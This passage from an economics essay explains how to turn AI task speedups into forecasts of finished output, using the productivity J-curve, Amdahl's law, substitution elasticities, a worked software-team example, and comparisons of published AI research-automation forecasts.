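The effect Acemoglu estimates would be too small to detect in these data. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. That revision and a new quarter's data raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, an increase about three times the yearly gain he expects from AI.

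### The case for delay

Small gains so far may mean only that firms need time to reorganise. Paul David, an economic historian, made the best-known version of this argument in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". Two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many factories that adopted electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which determined where each machine stood.

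The large gains from electrification came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. A forecaster in 1900 who multiplied the saving on power by power's share of factory costs would have missed these gains, because most of the benefit came from the new layout rather than cheaper power.

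Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, also describe a measurement problem. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to $9.5 million, and measured productivity falls by 5%. If the redesign is worth $500,000, the firm has produced as much as before, but national accounts often leave out this kind of investment. When all 100 employees return to normal work and produce $10.6 million, measured productivity rises by almost 12%, which overstates the gain because the earlier figure excluded the value of the redesign. Measured productivity therefore falls and then rises, in the shape of a J.

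After adjusting for uncounted investment related to software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that TFP was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. That adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. A similar error today could hide all of the gain that Acemoglu expects, but only part of the 1.1% a year that Tamkin and McCrory estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the effect for AI itself was small but growing in 2018.

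### Telling a delay from a lasting limit

Productivity figures can stay flat for years whether the gains from AI are delayed or subject to a lasting limit. The difference should appear inside firms once they have reorganised.

| What to measure | If firms need more time | If the bottleneck is lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Output of firms that reorganised several years ago | Well above that of similar firms that only bought the tools | About the same |
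| Output once staff finish setting up AI | Rises as they return to other work | Stays flat |
| Time spent checking AI's work | Falls as firms find better ways to check | Stays high |
| Share of wages paid for tasks AI doesn't speed up | Levels off or falls | Keeps rising |

The Danish data give an early hint about the first measure. Workplaces that combined encouragement, training and their own chatbots had more daily users than workplaces that did none of these (28% against 7%), but their workers' pay rose no faster. Pay is a poor stand-in for output, though, and two years is short compared with the four decades that factories took.

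Gains may also depend on better AI rather than better-organised firms. The jump in Claude Code users' commits after a new model came out suggests this. National figures can't separate these causes, because AI improves while firms reorganise. A fair test would compare firms that use the same model but reorganised at different times. Humlum and Vestergaard already know which of 7,000 Danish workplaces had trained their staff and bought chatbots by 2024, so later company accounts would allow a first comparison of those workplaces' output.

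## How to turn a task speedup into a forecast of output

A forecaster who studies a single team can do better than the national estimates, because they can find out where the saved hours go. The method has six steps, illustrated here with a software team that spends 1,000 hours on each release, 400 of them writing code, and reports that AI has made coding 30 times faster.

### Step 1: Name the finished output

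The output should be something a customer receives, at a stated quality. In this example, the output is the number of releases the team produces in a given number of working hours, with each release containing as many improvements as before. Katzenberg's forecast for animation did not define its measure this precisely, so people can read it as allowing either 250 artist-years for a film or only 25.

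As with films, a forecast of lead time depends on the step's share of the schedule rather than its share of the labour. If coding takes three weeks of a 12-week release, making it ten times faster shortens the schedule to 9.3 weeks.

### Step 2: Find the step's share of time before AI

Coding took 400 of the 1,000 hours, or 40%. Amdahl's formula requires the share from before the team adopted AI. If coding becomes ten times faster and the team does the same work, coding takes 40 of the remaining 640 hours, or about 6%. Using the later share in the formula would predict a gain of 6% instead of 56%. If only recent records exist, multiplying the 40 hours by the speedup recovers the original 400.

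The time share and the speedup must also describe the same work. METR notes that how people divide their time into tasks is often highly subjective. "Coding" may mean only typing new functions, or it may include reading old code and hunting for bugs. Applying a speedup measured on the narrow task to the time share of the broad one overstates the gain. METR raised this objection to the national estimate from Claude conversations.

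### Step 3: Correct the speedup

The team's figure of 30 covers only the tasks that programmers give to AI, and it leaves out the time they spend checking the results and bringing them up to the old standard.

| | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI | 390 | 13 |
| Coding still done by hand | 10 | 10 |
| Checking and repairing AI's code | 0 | 17 |
| All coding | 400 | 40 |

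The true speedup is therefore 10. The 2.5% of the coding that programmers still did themselves is alone enough to cut the speedup from 30 to about 17. Both columns should exclude any coding they do only because AI makes it quick.

If the repaired code is still worse than the old code, the forecaster should lower the estimate further. A better AI model doesn't necessarily raise the quality of the finished work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people took by about 8%. The models' own output also improved, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat. Users seemed to pull the work back towards their own usual standard.

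### Step 4: Choose a range for σ

With a 40% share and a tenfold speedup, the earlier formula for hours that can move between steps gives these results:

| σ | Gain in finished output | Share of hours spent coding afterwards | Code written, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times | 6% | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 17% | 4.4 times |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 40% | 10 times |
| 2 | 4.6 times | 87% | 22 times |

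The last two columns can help the forecaster choose a value for σ. If the team now writes about four times as much code and spends a sixth of its time on it, σ is probably near 0.5. Kwa prefers this kind of evidence to a measured coding speedup, because the amount of code also reflects how people choose to spend their time. The cautions about longer and less useful code at Anthropic also apply here.

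Without such evidence, a σ between 0 and 1 is reasonable for most teams, which here means a gain of 1.6 to 2.5 times. A σ of 2 would require extra code to replace much of the other work, for example if a team built five versions of a feature and let customers choose instead of spending weeks planning one.

These figures also hold only if programmers can take on the other work. If they can't, the gain disappears at σ = 0 and falls to 1.6 times at σ = 0.5.

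### Step 5: Add limits outside the process

Suppose a separate security department must approve every release and can handle only 50% more than it does now. The number of releases can't rise above 1.5 times its current level, even though the team could produce 1.6 to 2.5 times as many. The team might use the spare hours to put more into each release, but that would be a different output and need its own forecast.

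Other limits slow output without stopping it. In AI research, a labour gain of 1.9 times would produce a research gain of about 1.4 times under Greenblatt's exponents for labour and computing power. But economists don't agree on how well labour can make up for scarce computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that the two are substitutes in its baseline estimate but complements in an estimate that allows for the size of the most advanced AI models. A forecast based on only one of these results would look much more certain than it should.

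Listing physical inputs separately also helps. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector because AI can expand much faster than machinery or the workforce. A laboratory could likewise count its instruments and technicians separately from its analysts.

### Step 6: Ask what limits output next

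The security department is the software team's next limit. Until the department can approve more releases, faster coding won't increase the number of releases. If it hires more people or automates some approvals, the team's other 600 hours of work become the main constraint.

| σ | Coding becomes another 10 times faster | Everything else becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
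| 0.5 | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 3.8 times |
| 2 | 41 times | 5.2 times |

Both columns give the total gain compared with before AI. If σ is below about 0.74, doubling the speed of everything else adds more to that gain than another tenfold improvement in coding.

Suppose testing takes 250 of the 600 hours. If AI makes testing ten times faster too, the team's gain at σ = 0 rises from 1.6 to 2.4 times. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate when AI will be able to test this team's software, and that timing matters more here than the next improvement in coding. If there is an even chance of it happening within a year, reporting both gains with their probabilities is better than reporting their average of 2.0, which is unlikely to be right in either case.

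### When AI covers nearly all the work

The team's tenfold speedup made the whole job 1.6 times as fast at σ = 0, so the overall speedup was about 16% of the task speedup. Applying that percentage to later tools would be a mistake. If AI eventually does 99% of the work 100 times faster, the whole job will be about 50 times as fast by Amdahl's law, rather than the 16 times you would get by applying the percentage.

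| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Speedup of the whole job (σ = 0) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 91 |

A forecaster who had watched only coding improve might make the worse mistake of treating the current limit on output as permanent. While AI speeds up only 40% of the work, output stays below 1.7 times its original level, even if AI does that share instantly. The limit rises as soon as AI starts to speed up another step.

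Each percentage point of coverage also matters more as coverage rises. Going from 40% to 41% speeds up the job by less than 2%, while going from 98% to 99% speeds it up by about 50%, so forecasts near full automation are very sensitive to small omissions. At 99% coverage, the team's release takes about 20 hours, half of them human work. If the forecast left out a ten-hour approval process, the actual speedup would be 33x instead of 50x.

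### Signs that a bottleneck is giving way

Coverage is hard to measure directly, but a team's records can show whether the slow steps are getting faster. One sign is that reviewers spend less time on each change. This counts only if customers don't find more faults afterwards, because reviewers also get faster when they read less carefully.

Another sign is that people hand several steps to AI at once. If the team used to check the code, the tests and the release notes separately, and now checks only the finished release, it has removed two points where work waited for a person. As in the chaining model, this is easier when the steps are consecutive. Demirer and colleagues contrast a lecturer, who can ask AI for a whole set of slides and check only those, with a tutor, who prepares in short bursts between a student's questions. Firms may later redraw jobs so that one person oversees work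 that used to pass between several specialists, which would also remove the time lost in handoffs.

The most direct sign is that finished output grows faster than the output of earlier steps. If merged changes rise by 10% in a quarter and releases rise by 25%, more of the team's work is reaching customers. A team can also produce this pattern for a few months by clearing a backlog or splitting its releases into smaller ones, so the forecaster should check queue length and release size too. If the pattern lasts, the forecaster should return to step 2 and measure the shares again.

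### Bottlenecks in published forecasting models

Forecasters of AI research and economic growth make the same choices on a larger scale. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets σ between tasks at 0. It compares this with the σ of about 0.33 for coding tasks in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 for the economy up to 2030. Epoch AI's model of the world economy, *GATE* (2025), defaults to about 0.6 and allows values from 0.17 to 0.83.

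The table applies the formula from step 4 to each value of σ. The results are not the models' own forecasts, which depend on many other inputs.

| Model | σ between tasks | 40% of work 10 times faster | 90% of work 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 0 | 1.6 | 9 |
| AI Futures Project | 0.33 | 1.8 | 19 |
| Korinek and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.9 | 28 |
| *GATE* | 0.6 | 2.0 | 35 |

At 40% coverage the four values give nearly the same result, but at 90% the highest result is almost four times the lowest. The right value will therefore be hard to identify from data on partly automated work, although the choice matters a great deal at higher coverage.

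METR's model also shows that progress can be fast despite strict bottlenecks. It treats automated tasks as taking no time, so the gain always equals Amdahl's ceiling for f, the share of the work that AI does. METR assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a gain of 1.33 to 2 times. As computing power and software improve, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. In the median simulation, f passes 99% in 2032, and in most simulations research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The inputs are educated guesses, but the result shows that the forecast depends heavily on whether f keeps rising.

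The models differ more in how they treat limits outside the tasks. METR uses a σ of 1 between labour and computing power, so a shortage of either cannot cap progress. The AI Futures Project makes them slight complements, partly because it finds it implausible that unlimited chips alone would bring unlimited progress.

Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks continue to hold back research. In their most extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the other two scenarios, GDP is 1.6% and 8.3% higher. Even in the most extreme scenario, faster research accounts for well under one percentage point of the rise in labour productivity. They think this estimate is probably too low, because their model leaves out some ways that research speeds up further automation.

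In *GATE*, expanding the supply of chips quickly is costly, and people whose tasks AI takes over either move easily to the remaining tasks or stop working altogether. Most real workplaces lie between those extremes. The model also keeps σ constant, although the way AI and human work fit together will probably change over time, according to its documentation. The default value of σ comes from estimates for whole economies, not single jobs. Epoch AI says the results depend on the chosen assumptions and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers.

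In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that extrapolates the coding speedup at AI companies without modeling individual bottlenecks. It subtracts 1 from the speedup to leave only the part that AI adds, and assumes that this part keeps doubling at a steady rate. One of the project's forecasters put the current speedup at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the speedup at which AI could replace a company's programmers at 20. The part that AI adds would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

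This approach works only if the remaining bottlenecks are removed as quickly as earlier ones were. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the trend could slow if AI's trustworthiness improves more slowly than its technical skill. One forecaster also gives a 25% chance that steps missing from the model would lengthen the next stage, from automated coding to expert-level AI in nearly every field, to at least six months.

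### Checks against what happened

The AI Futures Project has twice corrected its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Its first model, from April 2025, predicted a superhuman AI programmer in January 2027 with every input at its median. The December 2025 version predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five additional years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point, partly because the first model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a programming error. Accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another year. The original forecast was therefore too early largely because it left out bottlenecks.

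AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the group's *AI 2027* scenario with events. It puts actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, though a different way of averaging gives 75% or 84%. AI's effect on research was behind schedule mainly because the group had overestimated it at the start, an error in step 3 that no choice of σ would have corrected. By August the group put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

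The scenario overestimated how well AI would do on a standard set of programming problems, predicting a best score of 85% by mid-2025 when the actual best was 74.5%. But it underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion when the figure reached about $20 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a separate survey, whose respondents also overestimated the programming score and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. A forecaster who had lowered these revenue predictions to allow for bottlenecks would have been even further off. However, revenue measures what customers pay for AI, and they may pay before it raises their own output.

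An older model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI automating AI research, originally gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do almost everything people can. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and software then improved faster than the model assumed, and updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

These comparisons test dates and overall pace, but not σ. METR considers it impractical to test its model on pre-2026 data because AI had automated so little research before 2025. A better test would be for forecasters to publish now the gains they predict at several levels of coverage, then compare each prediction with output once AI reaches that level.

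### Evidence to ask for

The table ranks the evidence someone might offer for a speedup, starting with the most informative.

| Evidence | What a forecaster can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A trial that gives AI to some teams at random and compares finished output, quality and use | The end-to-end gain for teams like these |
| Counts at every stage before and after adoption, with a comparison group | Where the gain shrinks and which step to examine next |
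| The step's time share before AI, plus a randomised trial that includes checking time | A range for the end-to-end gain, after choosing σ |
| Records of the tasks people gave to AI | A likely upper limit on their overall speedup |
| People's estimates of their own speed | Weak evidence of the gain, with a large possible error |
| A single impressive demonstration, or the share of work done by AI | That AI can do the task, but little about time saved |
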